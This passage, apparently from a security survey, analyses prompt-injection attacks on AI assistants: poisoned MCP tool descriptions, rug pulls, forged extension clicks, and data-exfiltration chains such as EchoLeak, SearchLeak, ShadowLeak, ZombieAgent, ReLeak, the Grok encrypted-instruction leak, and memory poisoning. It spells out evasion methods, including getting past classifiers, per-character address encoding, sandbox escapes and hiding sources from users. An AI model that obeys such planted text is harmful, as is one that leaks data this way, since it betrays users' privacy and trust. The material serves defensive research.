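The ChatGPT study gives only one line to attacks through tool descriptions, but a separate body of research covers them in apps that use MCP. The standard calls an app's side of the connection a server. *Weighing the Envelope* credits the security company Invariant Labs with naming three forms of "tool poisoning", the general term for these attacks. In the simplest form, the developer hides an instruction in a tool's description. In a "rug pull", the developer changes a tool after users have approved it. In "tool shadowing", the description of one tool changes how the model uses another.

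People who approve a tool may never see the instructions planted in it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that instructions can be invisible in an assistant's interface even though the model reads them, for instance when the attacker hides them with zero-width characters.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest measurement of this attack. The researchers wrote 1,348 test cases using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each case, they placed a malicious tool description beside the genuine ones, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded which tools it tried to call. An attack counted as a success only if the model misused a genuine tool, and the malicious tool did not have to run.

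The cases follow three patterns. In the first, the malicious tool imitates something common, such as a clock, and its description requires the model to read the user's private login key before giving the time. In the second, the tool poses as a background security check that must happen before any work on files. The third pattern alters an input, for example by replacing the recipient's address whenever the user sends an email. This pattern succeeded most often, at 46.7 percent on average, compared with 26.7 percent for the fake background checks. Wang, Gao and colleagues suggest that altered inputs are harder for the model to detect because the user did ask for the email and only one detail is wrong. The Osaka attack works the same way.

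Attacks succeeded in 36.5 percent of all cases. The rate varied by model, from 5.1 percent for a version of Qwen3-14b that answers without reasoning first to 72.8 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but it did so in fewer than 3 percent of cases, and attacks on it succeeded 34.3 percent of the time. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model carried on with the user's request. In 18.9 percent of the failures, the model tried to call the malicious tool itself. The researchers did not count this as a success, although the attacker had clearly influenced the model.

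In another respect, the figures overstate the danger, because many of the attacks counted as successes only get the model to read a login key into its context. The attacker still needs a way to get the key out.

Wang, Gao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. The evidence is strong for reasoning, since the attack success rate against Qwen3-8b rose from 14.0 to 41.8 percent when it reasoned before answering. The evidence is weaker for size. Qwen3-14b was harder to attack than the smaller Qwen3-8b, both with and without reasoning, and the 235-billion-parameter version was harder to attack than the 32-billion one.

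All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. But in May 2026, the ChatGPT researchers found that text in a tool description still influenced GPT-5.5 Thinking.

#### Why the wording matters

Planted instructions written for one place in the context can fail completely in another. Wang, Gao and colleagues took attacks from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. The success rate fell to 0.1 percent on Qwen3-8b with reasoning and to zero without it. A tool result is the newest text in the context when the model reads it, so the model may treat a bare command there as its next step. A tool description is loaded at the start, along with many others. An instruction planted there needs to include a condition for when the model should act, and a plausible reason helps.

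An assistant that ignores commands planted in descriptions during testing may still follow other kinds of commands planted there. Good results on benchmarks built around tool results also don't show that it is safe from malicious descriptions.

Adding stock phrases that mark an instruction as important, or tell the model to disregard everything else, raised the average success rate by less than three percentage points. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of these phrases lowered the success rate for altered inputs from 47.7 to 6.4 percent. That fits the explanation Ye and colleagues gave for failed attacks on web pages, that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks.

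*MCPXKIT* (2025) reports higher rates for attacks in which one tool's description affects another tool. Shadowing succeeded more than 70 percent of the time, and so did a simpler trick in which a malicious tool's description claims that it is the best choice. Each case had only ten runs, however, and eight successes in ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The simpler trick is also hard to distinguish from advertising, since honest developers have reason to describe their tools favourably too.

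### Tools that change after approval

Approving a tool protects a user only if the tool stays the same. *ETDI* (2025) explains how a developer can exploit this with a rug pull, which means changing a tool after the user has approved it. A typical assistant records the approval by the tool's name and does not fetch and check the full definition again before each use. In the paper's example, a user approves an app that supplies a daily wallpaper. The developer later changes the app so that it also searches the Documents folder for files with financial keywords and uploads them. Because the name and version number stay the same, the assistant does not ask for approval again.

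*MCPGuard* (2025) recounts a case involving WhatsApp that Invariant Labs disclosed. A tool that offered daily trivia changed so that it sent the user's chat history to a phone number the attacker controlled, while still appearing to deliver trivia.

Neither account gives a success rate. A rate would mean little for the wallpaper app, because its new code steals the data and the model only has to use the tool as before. The trivia tool is a closer example of cross-app compromise, because the chat history belonged to a different service. An assistant could catch some rug pulls by storing a digital fingerprint of each tool's definition and asking the user to approve it again when it changes, but the user would then have to judge whether the new text is harmful. A fingerprint of the description would also miss a change made only in the code on the developer's server, where a wallpaper app could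 start uploading files.

### Tools that harvest another tool's data

A malicious tool can obtain another tool's data without any instruction that looks out of place. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied LangChain and Llama-Index, two toolkits for building assistants, both of which include libraries of third-party tools. Their malicious tools are presented as useful additions to a popular tool, such as for preparing its input or checking its output. The model then calls the malicious tool just before or after the popular one and passes it the data as a normal step in the task.

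One of the researchers' targets is a YouTube search tool that expects its input as a comma-separated list. They wrote a second tool that offers to prepare the list. This tool does so, but it also sends every query to the attacker's server. For searches about a particular presidential candidate, the server can return a query about a scandal instead. The user then gets real YouTube results for a query they didn't make. An approval prompt would be of limited use, because each call looks like a sensible step towards what the user wanted.

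To find out how many tools are vulnerable to this, Li and colleagues built a program that creates a malicious companion for any given tool and runs the two together in a test assistant. The companion could insert itself into the task for 75 percent of the 66 real tools tested. Among those, it could collect data in 72 percent of cases and alter it in 68 percent, or slightly over half of all the tools tested for each. These figures are the share of tools against which at least one attack worked, not the chance that a single attempt succeeds. They also assume that a developer has already added the malicious tool to the assistant.

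In *Trivial Trojans* (2025), a very simple MCP server obtained sensitive financial data through the assistant's access to another server. The paper demonstrates a single case and gives no success rate. It recommends that servers declare at installation which other servers they need to work with, which MCP has not required. *MCP-DPT* (2026) notes that MCP has no built-in equivalent of the browser rule that keeps websites' data apart.

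*Beyond the Protocol* (2025) describes an attack that begins at a server whose code and descriptions are harmless. One of the server's tools reads a web page that contains a planted, invisible instruction. The tool returns the page's text, which leads the assistant to call other tools. This is essentially the 2023 plugin attack on a newer standard.

### When a browser extension needs no planted text

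One program can also steer an assistant without deceiving the model. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension from Anthropic that lets Claude act in the user's browser. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported on a flaw that Manifold Security had found in it. Claude's website can show buttons for sample tasks, and clicking one loads a ready-made prompt into the extension's side panel. Any other extension with permission to run scripts on that website could create such a button and simulate the click. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check.

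The rival extension could choose among nine fixed tasks. Three were practice exercises, three operated DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document with its comments. Anthropic had written all nine prompts, so the attacker supplied no text. Manifold classed the flaw as indirect prompt injection, but the term fits only loosely, since the instruction did not come from content the model was reading. The fault was in the ordinary code of Anthropic's extension, so training a model to distrust outside text would have made no difference. The flaw appeared whether the user had chosen Opus, Sonnet or Fable as the model.

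By default, Claude for Chrome asks before it acts, so a forged click would only bring up an approval box. For users who had turned on the mode that skips approval, the task ran without a prompt. Manifold rated the severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the first case and 9.6 in the second. Manifold demonstrated that the extension accepts a forged click and loads the task. A task that reads email does not by itself send the email to the attacker, and the report does not describe that happening.

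The nine fixed tasks were the result of an earlier attack. In April 2026 the security company LayerX showed that Claude for Chrome trusted any script running on Claude's website, so another extension could give it an attacker's instructions. LayerX said this flaw, known as ClaudeBleed, turned Claude into a confused deputy that could take data from Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub or send emails in the user's name. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside scripts to the fixed list. This stopped attackers from writing their own prompts but did not establish whether the user or a script was clicking.

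Manifold reported the forged click on May 21. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, saying the company was already tracking the underlying problem as ClaudeBleed. The outlet unpacked the version current in July, found that the check was still missing, and knew of no patch as of July 14. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reported the extension's general release to all paid plans in late August.

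*One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, September 2026) describes related weaknesses that the company Forever Security reported in five other browser assistants, including Claude in Chrome. Each assistant accepts commands from one trusted web page, and an extension with two common permissions could insert code into that page to send its own commands. This let the extension control the AI agent in four of the products. In Chrome itself, the extension could not control the agent, but it could read the user's files and turn on the camera and microphone. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed Edge in July. The findings for the other three products rest on Forever Security's own account, and the company reported no real attacks.

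A later demonstration from the same company shows how an approval prompt can fail. Dispatch is a feature that lets people send tasks from their phones to Claude Desktop, a program that can run commands on a computer. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman found that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on Claude's website, which a browser extension can control. His test script sent four messages in the user's name, asking Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because the package was unfamiliar, but agreed after a reassuring follow-up, also sent in the user's name. Claude asked for permission, but the request appeared on the web page that the script controlled, and the script clicked "Allow". The package then opened Calculator, a standard harmless way to show that an attacker could have run another program.

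Claude treated these messages as the user's. The software could detect nothing wrong with their role label, and the approvals had come through the proper button. Weizman argues that a signed-in web session is not enough evidence that a person authorised a command on their machine. His test ran the browser and Claude Desktop on one computer. The same route should reach a second computer signed in to the same account, such as an employee's work laptop, but he did not show that.

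The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic had accepted the finding as valid in May and closed it as a duplicate of a problem it already knew about. In October, Anthropic told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, targeting the end of that month. In early November, Dispatch was closed to new users but still available to some existing subscribers, and the researchers said the flaw could still be exploited.

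## Demonstrations of data theft through emails, documents and web pages

An app that redirects a hotel search to Osaka does its damage as soon as the model follows the app's instructions. Data theft requires four steps: the assistant retrieves the attacker's text, the model follows its instructions, the model gathers private data, and the data reaches the attacker. An assistant with the lethal trifecta makes all four possible, but a defence that reliably stops any one of them prevents the theft.

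Researchers have completed this chain on many released products. Microsoft 365 Copilot has one of the longest records of these attacks. Several teams have broken it since January 2025, and Microsoft has kept repairing it. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, Teams chats, and files in OneDrive and SharePoint. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but anyone outside can email them text that Copilot may read.

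### EchoLeak, from the inbox to the attacker

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found the flaw it called EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft. The flaw became public in June, after it was fixed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim Labs' own account, describes every step.

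The attack began with an email that the victim never had to open. Copilot did have to retrieve it, and Copilot retrieves only what seems relevant to the user's question. Many such systems convert each passage of text into a point in a mathematical space, where passages with similar meanings lie close together, and fetch those nearest to the question. A short email occupies one point, so few questions would retrieve it.

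Ravia's team therefore wanted to spread the planted instruction across the space. They considered sending many garbled copies, because swapping a few characters moves a passage's point but leaves the text readable to a language model. In a test with an OpenAI conversion model, garbling lowered the similarity between two versions of a text to as little as 0.7, where 1 means identical. Two phrases on unrelated subjects, greeting cards and the philosophy of science, scored higher. But the team didn't know how Copilot's own retrieval worked, so they chose a simpler method. They wrote one long email in sections, each presented as a guide to a different staff matter, such as joining the company or taking a leave of absence, and repeated the instruction in every section. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't say how often.

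Microsoft had trained classifiers to detect and block planted instructions before the model read them. The email got past the classifiers because it addressed its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. A classifier strict enough to catch it would probably have blocked a lot of ordinary office email too.

Other attackers also have to get past the model's caution. Willison recounts a 2025 attack on the coding assistant Cursor in which the company Zenity Labs tried to steal a login key from a developer's files. Models often refuse to steal keys, so the instruction Zenity planted in a customer support ticket called the key by an innocent name and described what it looked like. The model complied at least some of the time.

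The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context, so the attacker didn't need to know what that was. The context could include anything the user had said earlier in the chat and any document Copilot had fetched for the question, but not the whole mailbox. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation made the model use data from inside it.

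Getting the data out took the most work. A web address can contain any text, and the server it points to normally records the full address of every request. If a model writes a secret into an address on the attacker's server, the attacker receives the secret as soon as anything opens that address. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter did not catch a less common way of writing them. The researchers could use that notation to show the user a link containing the secret, and one click would have sent it.

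The researchers then used the same notation for an image, because a browser loads images without a click. The browser could load images only from approved sites, most of them Microsoft's own, so the researchers looked for one that would forward requests elsewhere. They found one in SharePoint, but the user would have had to accept an invitation first. A Teams address forwarded the browser's request to the attacker's server without an invitation. The email also told its "recipient" never to refer to it, so Copilot didn't list it among its sources.

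The victim only had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, dates Microsoft's first repair work to April, and Microsoft applied a fix on its own servers in May. Microsoft said attackers had not obtained any sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

### Links, images and lists of approved sites

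Images were a known way to leak data long before EchoLeak. Microsoft had already fixed an image leak in Bing Chat and Anthropic had fixed one in Claude, while OpenAI declined at the time to fix the one in ChatGPT, according to *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red. An assistant can prevent these leaks by not loading outside images. Links are a less effective way to steal data because somebody has to click them, and removing outside links from answers prevents those leaks. Because users want images and links, vendors usually approve certain sites and block the rest.

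These lists fail when an attacker can receive data through an address they allow. Salesforce's assistant Agentforce could load images from a domain that Salesforce had once used and let expire. In an attack described by Willison, researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and submitted an instruction through a company's public enquiry form. When an employee asked the assistant about the enquiry, customers' email addresses went to the researchers' server. Google's coding tool Antigravity let its browser visit, by default, a public service where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that works with a user's files, allowed traffic to Anthropic's own programming interface, and the security company PromptArmor used that access to extract files.

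An approved site is therefore safe only if no outsider can receive anything there and the site never forwards requests. In 2026, Microsoft's list of approved sites again included one that forwards requests. Varonis, a data security company, found an attack chain it named SearchLeak, which Taler (2026) made public in June.

SearchLeak started with a link rather than an email in the inbox. The link led to the genuine Microsoft page for Copilot's enterprise search and contained a prompt in its address. Tools that check links for fraud let it through because the address was Microsoft's. One click opened the page, and Copilot carried out the prompt as though the user had typed it. This is a borderline case of indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's text arrived in the place reserved for the user's input.

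The prompt told Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of an image. Microsoft had a filter that turned any web code in Copilot's answer into plain text, which a browser would not act on, but the filter ran only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it requested the image before the filter ran. Bing was on the list of approved image sites, and its search-by-image feature fetches any picture whose address it receives. The browser sent the request to Bing, which forwarded the stolen title to the attacker's server.

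The published attack steals the subject line of one email, which can be enough to expose a login code, since many services put the code there. Taler says an attacker could also have stolen salary records and acquisition plans. This follows from Copilot's access to the user's files, but the published example does not show it. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and had fixed it by the time Taler's account appeared. Taler reports no thefts by real attackers. He advises vendors to sanitize an answer as the browser displays it, and to treat any approved site that fetches web addresses for its visitors as a possible route for stolen data.

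### Web searches and opened pages

Search terms go to a search company, where an attacker normally can't read them. The tool that opens the search results is more dangerous, because one of those pages may belong to the attacker. In October 2025 the security team at Brave, a browser maker, demonstrated this on Fellou, an AI-driven browser. The user only asked Fellou to visit a page. Instructions on that page made it open the user's Gmail, read the title of the latest email, and then visit an outside address with that title attached. Willison, who describes the test, noted that Brave did not make clear whether the vendor had fixed the flaw.

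In June 2025 the security company Radware reported ShadowLeak, an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads many sources, including a connected Gmail account, and writes a report. The attacker sent the victim an email with instructions in tiny or white text. When the user asked Deep Research for a task that involved both Gmail and the web, it read the email, collected data from the inbox and opened a web address that contained the data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*, an employer's security tools could not detect the request because it came from OpenAI's computers and never crossed the victim's network. OpenAI patched the flaw in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), and told Radware about the fix on September 3.

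The fix allowed ChatGPT to open an address only exactly as it had received it, so the model could no longer attach a name or a password to the end. The same month, Radware followed with another attack, which it called ZombieAgent. This time the malicious email contained an address for each letter and digit, with instructions to open them in the order that spelled out the data. This complied with the rule because ChatGPT opened each address unaltered. BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data* gives the example of a person's name, which the attacker's server receives one character at a time.

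No rule about altering addresses could have been enough, because an assistant can leak data through its choice of which address to request. If it can choose freely among n addresses that an attacker can watch, each request carries up to log₂ n bits of information. Thirty-six addresses, one for each letter and digit, carry about 5.2 bits per request. Ten addresses are enough to send a six-digit login code in six requests, and two would also work but take longer.

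OpenAI's second fix, on December 16, 2025, stopped ChatGPT from opening links in emails unless they appeared in a well-known public index, according to Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. This addresses the cause more directly than the first fix, since an attacker's new addresses are unlikely to be in the index.

In September 2025, Anthropic had adopted a rule like OpenAI's first one for Claude's page-fetching tool. Claude may fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, including those in some tool results. Willison thought this would stop the common form of theft, in which the model builds the address itself, but pointed out that untrusted text often ends up in places from which Claude may take addresses. A prepared list of addresses might satisfy the rule, but Radware demonstrated its attack on ChatGPT,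 which does not establish that Claude would carry it out. Developers can also restrict Anthropic's tool to named sites, which is a stronger protection if none of those sites can relay data.

#### Rovo and the switch that left a tool behind

Atlassian's AI assistant, Rovo, works across Jira, which companies use to track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. Administrators can turn off web search for the whole organisation, but in August 2026 PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* showed that company data could still leak with web search turned off.

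In the demonstration, an employee uploads a guide to managing task backlogs that contains a hidden instruction, and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as it should. It then adds the text of tickets and documents to an address on the attacker's site and opens that address without asking for approval. The administrator's setting had removed the web search tool but left the tool that opens the results. If the employee returns to the chat later, the chat shows sensible suggestions for the tickets and no sign of the theft.

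PromptArmor calls this a zero-click attack, although the victim in the demonstration had to find the attacker's file and upload it. PromptArmor says that outside material already in Atlassian, such as a customer's support ticket, would also work; that attack would be closer to zero-click. Rovo also displays images in its answers, which gives an attacker a second way to get data out, one that doesn't use the page-opening tool.

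PromptArmor reported both problems on May 23. Atlassian thanked the company and assigned a case number, but then did not respond to over two months of follow-up messages. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. A working fix would have to either remove the page-opening tool along with the search tool, or stop the page-opening tool from opening addresses that Rovo had composed. It would also have to deal with images separately.

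### ReLeak: images again, saved files and code

By mid-2025, Microsoft (2025) was describing several layers of protection against planted instructions, including firmer standing instructions to the model, detection tools, and Spotlighting, a technique that marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Aim's researchers, who had joined Cato Networks in September 2025, tested Copilot again in 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three new zero-click chains on December 3.

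All three chains began like EchoLeak, with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary work question. Microsoft's protections against planted instructions blocked none of them. The chains differed in how the data got out.

In one demonstration, Copilot put confidential information into an image's address. The victim's browser loaded the image, and Bing passed the request to the attacker's server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, noted that this was much like the last stage of SearchLeak, except that SearchLeak had needed a click.

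Another attack used saved files. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and store them in OneDrive or SharePoint. The planted instruction made it write a link containing the stolen data into such a file. Microsoft's servers then processed the file in the background and followed the link. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that in Cato's tests, the data arrived between one and eight minutes after the chat had ended, even if nobody opened the file. A filter on Copilot's answers would not have caught this, because the link was in the file, not the chat. The browser's list of approved sites would not have stopped it either, because the browser made no request. To prevent this, either the background software must not contact outside addresses, or Copilot must keep them out of the files it writes.

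The remaining chain used Copilot's ability to write short Python programs and run them in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment which, according to Microsoft's documentation, allows no network traffic in or out. The researchers got around this restriction, and a program then sent the data directly to their server. A sandbox prevents this kind of theft only if something outside it, which the program can't interfere with, blocks the traffic. Microsoft's promised network block and Atlassian's switch were both correct in principle, but in each case someone had to attack the product to discover the gap.

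According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft fixed the code chain on September 17, the saved-file chain on November 11 and the image chain on November 15. The image chain stayed open for at least 87 days after Microsoft learned of it. Microsoft made the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

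The security company Rubrik also got past the sandbox, as Cato had. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), published in August 2026, describes Rubrik's attack, which began when a user asked Copilot about a malicious document. The attacker then had a live connection to the chat and could send prompts, read Copilot's replies and use them to decide what to ask for next. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the attacker had to write every instruction in advance and trust the model to pick something valuable.

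PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a similar remote connection in Copilot Cowork, a version of Copilot that carries out longer tasks. The attacker gained access through a malicious "Skill", an add-on for the agent, and could retrieve Outlook mail, SharePoint files and past chats.

### Outgoing messages

If an assistant can send messages, an attacker may be able to steal data through them without any trick with addresses. In June 2025 Cato demonstrated an attack on Atlassian's MCP server, the app that lets other companies' assistants use Jira. An outsider files a support ticket containing a planted instruction. When an employee asks the assistant to handle the ticket, the assistant reads internal data and posts it in a reply that the outsider can see. To prevent this, Willison advised requiring a person's confirmation before the assistant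 posts anything an outsider could read.

Messages that an agent sends only to the user or their colleagues can still leak data. In May 2026 Willison described such a leak in Copilot Cowork. The agent's messages could include images from outside sites, so data could leave when the user opened the message. The leaked data could be as small as a link, because OneDrive can create download links that work without a login, and an attacker who obtained one could download the whole file. Blocking outside images in messages written by the agent would close this route, whoever the recipient was.

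### How much a demonstration proves

Most of the companies that found these flaws sell protection against them. Ravia's account of EchoLeak introduces "scope violations" as a new category of threat and ends by offering Aim's product to stop them. Cato, Varonis, Radware, Rubrik and PromptArmor also sell security products or services. These companies have good reason to publish their successful attacks in dramatic terms and little reason to publish failed attempts.

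This matters less for the basic finding than for the conclusions that build on it. Microsoft's and OpenAI's fixes are good evidence that the attack paths existed, since the companies would be unlikely to have changed their software for attacks that did not work. The evidence for Rovo is somewhat weaker because it consists of PromptArmor's screenshots and server logs, and Atlassian has neither confirmed nor denied the attack.

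The accounts don't include how often an attack works. EchoLeak succeeded only if Copilot retrieved the email, obeyed it and wrote the address correctly, and Ravia gives no rate for any of these steps. A low rate would not make the flaw harmless, because an attacker can email thousands of employees at almost no cost. Willison writes that in application security, "99% is a failing grade". But these reports don't contain enough information to estimate how much data such attacks would take from a typical company.

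The demonstrations also don't show that anyone lost data. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) called ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but ReLeak was a security company's research, and its finders knew of no victims. The lack of known victims is only modestly reassuring, because a ShadowLeak theft would have left no trace on the victim's network, and a Rovo theft left none in the chat. Vendors can search their own records, and Microsoft may have done so before stating that EchoLeak had harmed no customers, but Ravia reports the statement without saying how Microsoft checked.

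Some vendors do not regard such paths as flaws to fix one by one. When a researcher reported that Antigravity leaked data through images, Google classified the report as intended behaviour. On its page for bug hunters, Google lists data theft by prompt injection in Antigravity as a known issue that earns no reward, though it also says it is working on fixes. Cursor told Zenity that the problem was known, and advised users to review every MCP server and connect only those that handle trusted content. Willison thinks few people could follow that advice, because a stranger's text can get in in so many ways.

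### Patching one exit at a time

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak's image chain all ended with a browser requesting a picture from a Microsoft address that forwarded the request to the attacker. In 2025 the forwarding address belonged to Teams. Ravia's account of that attack included the full list of approved sites, and Bing was on it. A year later Varonis got data out through Bing, and within weeks of Varonis's publication Cato reported to Microsoft that it could do so too. Microsoft has not explained in detail what it changed each time, so Cato may have used a different function of Bing. Either way, fixing one forwarding address did not lead Microsoft to remove the others.

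OpenAI's experience with Radware was similar, and so was Salesforce's at first. Salesforce corrected its list of approved sites, then stopped its assistant from producing links to any untrusted address, including sites nobody has thought of yet.

New features create ways to steal data faster than old ones are closed. Two of Cato's three attack chains relied on Copilot's ability to save files and run code. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory published in May, reported a further data leak in Copilot. In August, Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 35* (2026) covered another flaw, CoSnitch, which combined data theft with tampering with stored memory. These reports don't show that Copilot is less safe than its competitors, since it is a tempting target that many researchers study, and Microsoft publishes advisories that a less open company might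 not. Cato's researchers also used AI agents to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Attackers can use such agents too, so a narrow patch may not last as long as it once did.

The patches were still useful, since each one ended an attack that worked. Rehberger argues in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* that vendors can realistically enforce a rule only at the point where data leaves the system, because no deterministic fix exists for the injection itself. The record of the past two years supports blocking data at that point, but it counts against doing so by listing known escape routes. A year after EchoLeak, Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made".

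The alternative is to block every way of sending data out once a conversation contains a stranger's text, as Dongol's fence does, and to unblock one only with the user's approval. This would have stopped all three ReLeak chains, provided the block also covered the sandbox and the software that processes saved files. But after reading a customer's email, Copilot would have to ask before showing an outside image, saving a document containing a link or sending a reply.

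## Attacks on stored memory

Most of the attacks described so far end with the chat in which they began. Attacks on stored memory can extend to other chats, because the assistant can bring that memory into later ones. An attacker who can read the memory may learn what the user said in other chats, and an attacker who can write to it can affect future chats.

Memory is a useful target for attackers because it gathers in one place information that people usually spread across separate services. A user might give a home address to a shopping app, a diagnosis to a medical app and payment details to a travel app, all through one assistant. If the assistant saves these details, they may appear in the context of a later, unrelated chat, where a planted instruction can direct the model to send them out. The attacker doesn't need access to the apps that collected them. A malicious app might not even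 need an injection, since ChatGPT can share relevant memories with an app it uses.

Writing to memory lets an attacker cause harm later. A false memory may remain after the user has deleted the chat and removed the app that planted it. It can also carry a stranger's text into another chat. That undermines the precautions of a user who, knowing about the lethal trifecta, reads strangers' emails in one chat and works on private files in another so that the model never has both in its context. Dongol's fence withdraws risky tools once the assistant reads untrusted text, but those tools would be available again in the next chat unless the assistant also treated its memories as untrusted.

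### The Grok leak

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (August 2026) describes an attack on Grok, xAI's assistant. The user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains a block of encrypted text, the material for the key, and directions for decrypting the text. Grok runs a Python program to decrypt it, and the output contains the attacker's instructions. Following them, Grok assembles another "decryption key", which is really a string containing the user's name, rough location, subscription plan and every message the user has typed in the conversation. Grok then opens an address on the attacker's server with that string attached. In the demonstration, it did not ask for confirmation or show a warning. Adversa calls the attack zero-click, though the user has to ask about a page the attacker controls.

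Filters missed the instructions because they inspect text without running the code needed to decrypt it, and strongly encrypted text looks random. The page contained everything needed to decrypt the message. Earlier attacks used simpler codes, such as base64, which a language model can often read unaided. With strong encryption, the model has to run code, so it receives the instructions as the output of its own program. Adversa argues that models trust such output more than text from a web page. That fits the role confusion described earlier, but Adversa published no figures comparing the encrypted instructions with the same ones in plain text.

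The headline refers to chat histories, but the demonstration took messages from the open conversation and account details, not memories saved from other chats. The account details are still relevant because xAI's software puts some of them into the context of every chat. In 2024, Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* described how Rehberger used a malicious image to make Grok leak data. After his first report, xAI had added the user's name, handle and region to Grok's standing instructions, so anyone who hijacked a chat could get at least those. Memories that an assistant loads automatically would be exposed in the same way. Three volunteers reproduced the leak on their own accounts, but xAI closed the report, saying the flaw had no practical impact.

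Adversa reported the encrypted attack to xAI on June 3, 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not answer two further messages in August. The attack still worked on August 19, and Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported the next day that Grok was still leaking data. It is unclear whether xAI has later fixed it. After ShadowLeak, OpenAI adopted a rule that lets the model open an address only exactly as it received it. The same rule would block this version of the attack without any decryption, because Grok composed the address itself.

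### How a false memory takes hold

Attackers could plant memories in ChatGPT almost as soon as OpenAI added the feature. In 2024 Rehberger showed that documents, images and web pages could make it store false facts, for example that the user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix. OpenAI classed his report as a safety issue, not a security flaw. That September he planted a more damaging memory, which made ChatGPT's Mac app send him everything the user typed and every reply. The app sent the data by loading an image from his server, and it continued to do so in new chats. OpenAI then blocked the use of images to send data out, but text from outside sources could still create memories.

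Rehberger later planted false memories in Google's Gemini, and researchers at Princeton University did the same in cryptocurrency agents. Microsoft (2026) has reported that companies used the technique to plant recommendations for their own products.

A write attack succeeds only if the assistant reads the attacker's text, saves something from it, retrieves that memory in a later session and acts on it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives an example of an attack that needs no obvious command. An outside attacker emails a user and claims that a colleague has a new email address. The user's agent reads the message and saves the address. Days later, the user asks the agent to write to the colleague, and the agent sends the email to the attacker.

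Exposure is the easiest stage for the attacker, who only has to know the user's address. The user may be absent when it happens. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that many personal agents check the inbox on a schedule and notify the user only if they find something important. At this stage, the assistant's software could filter incoming text before the model reads it.

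Next, the assistant has to save the claim. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model can save a memory by calling a tool. In other systems, a separate program such as Mem0 reads the conversation and picks out what to keep. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) note in *Hidden in Memory* that such a program works separately from the chat, so the assistant has already taken in the attacker's text by the time the program runs. A check on saving would therefore have to be part of that program. The attacker also needs the assistant not to mention the saved memory, because models tend to tell users what they have done, and a user who sees an unfamiliar memory can delete it.

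Retrieval is harder to arrange, because the attacker cannot see what the user will ask later. Many systems fetch only the memories closest in meaning to the current request, much as Copilot fetched emails in EchoLeak. But the attacker can guess at common requests, such as sending an email or booking a meeting, and reword the planted memory to resemble them. Both Torres and colleagues and Pulipaka and colleagues automated this by scoring each wording against n likely requests:

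score = (1/n) × (cos(m, q₁) + … + cos(m, qₙ))

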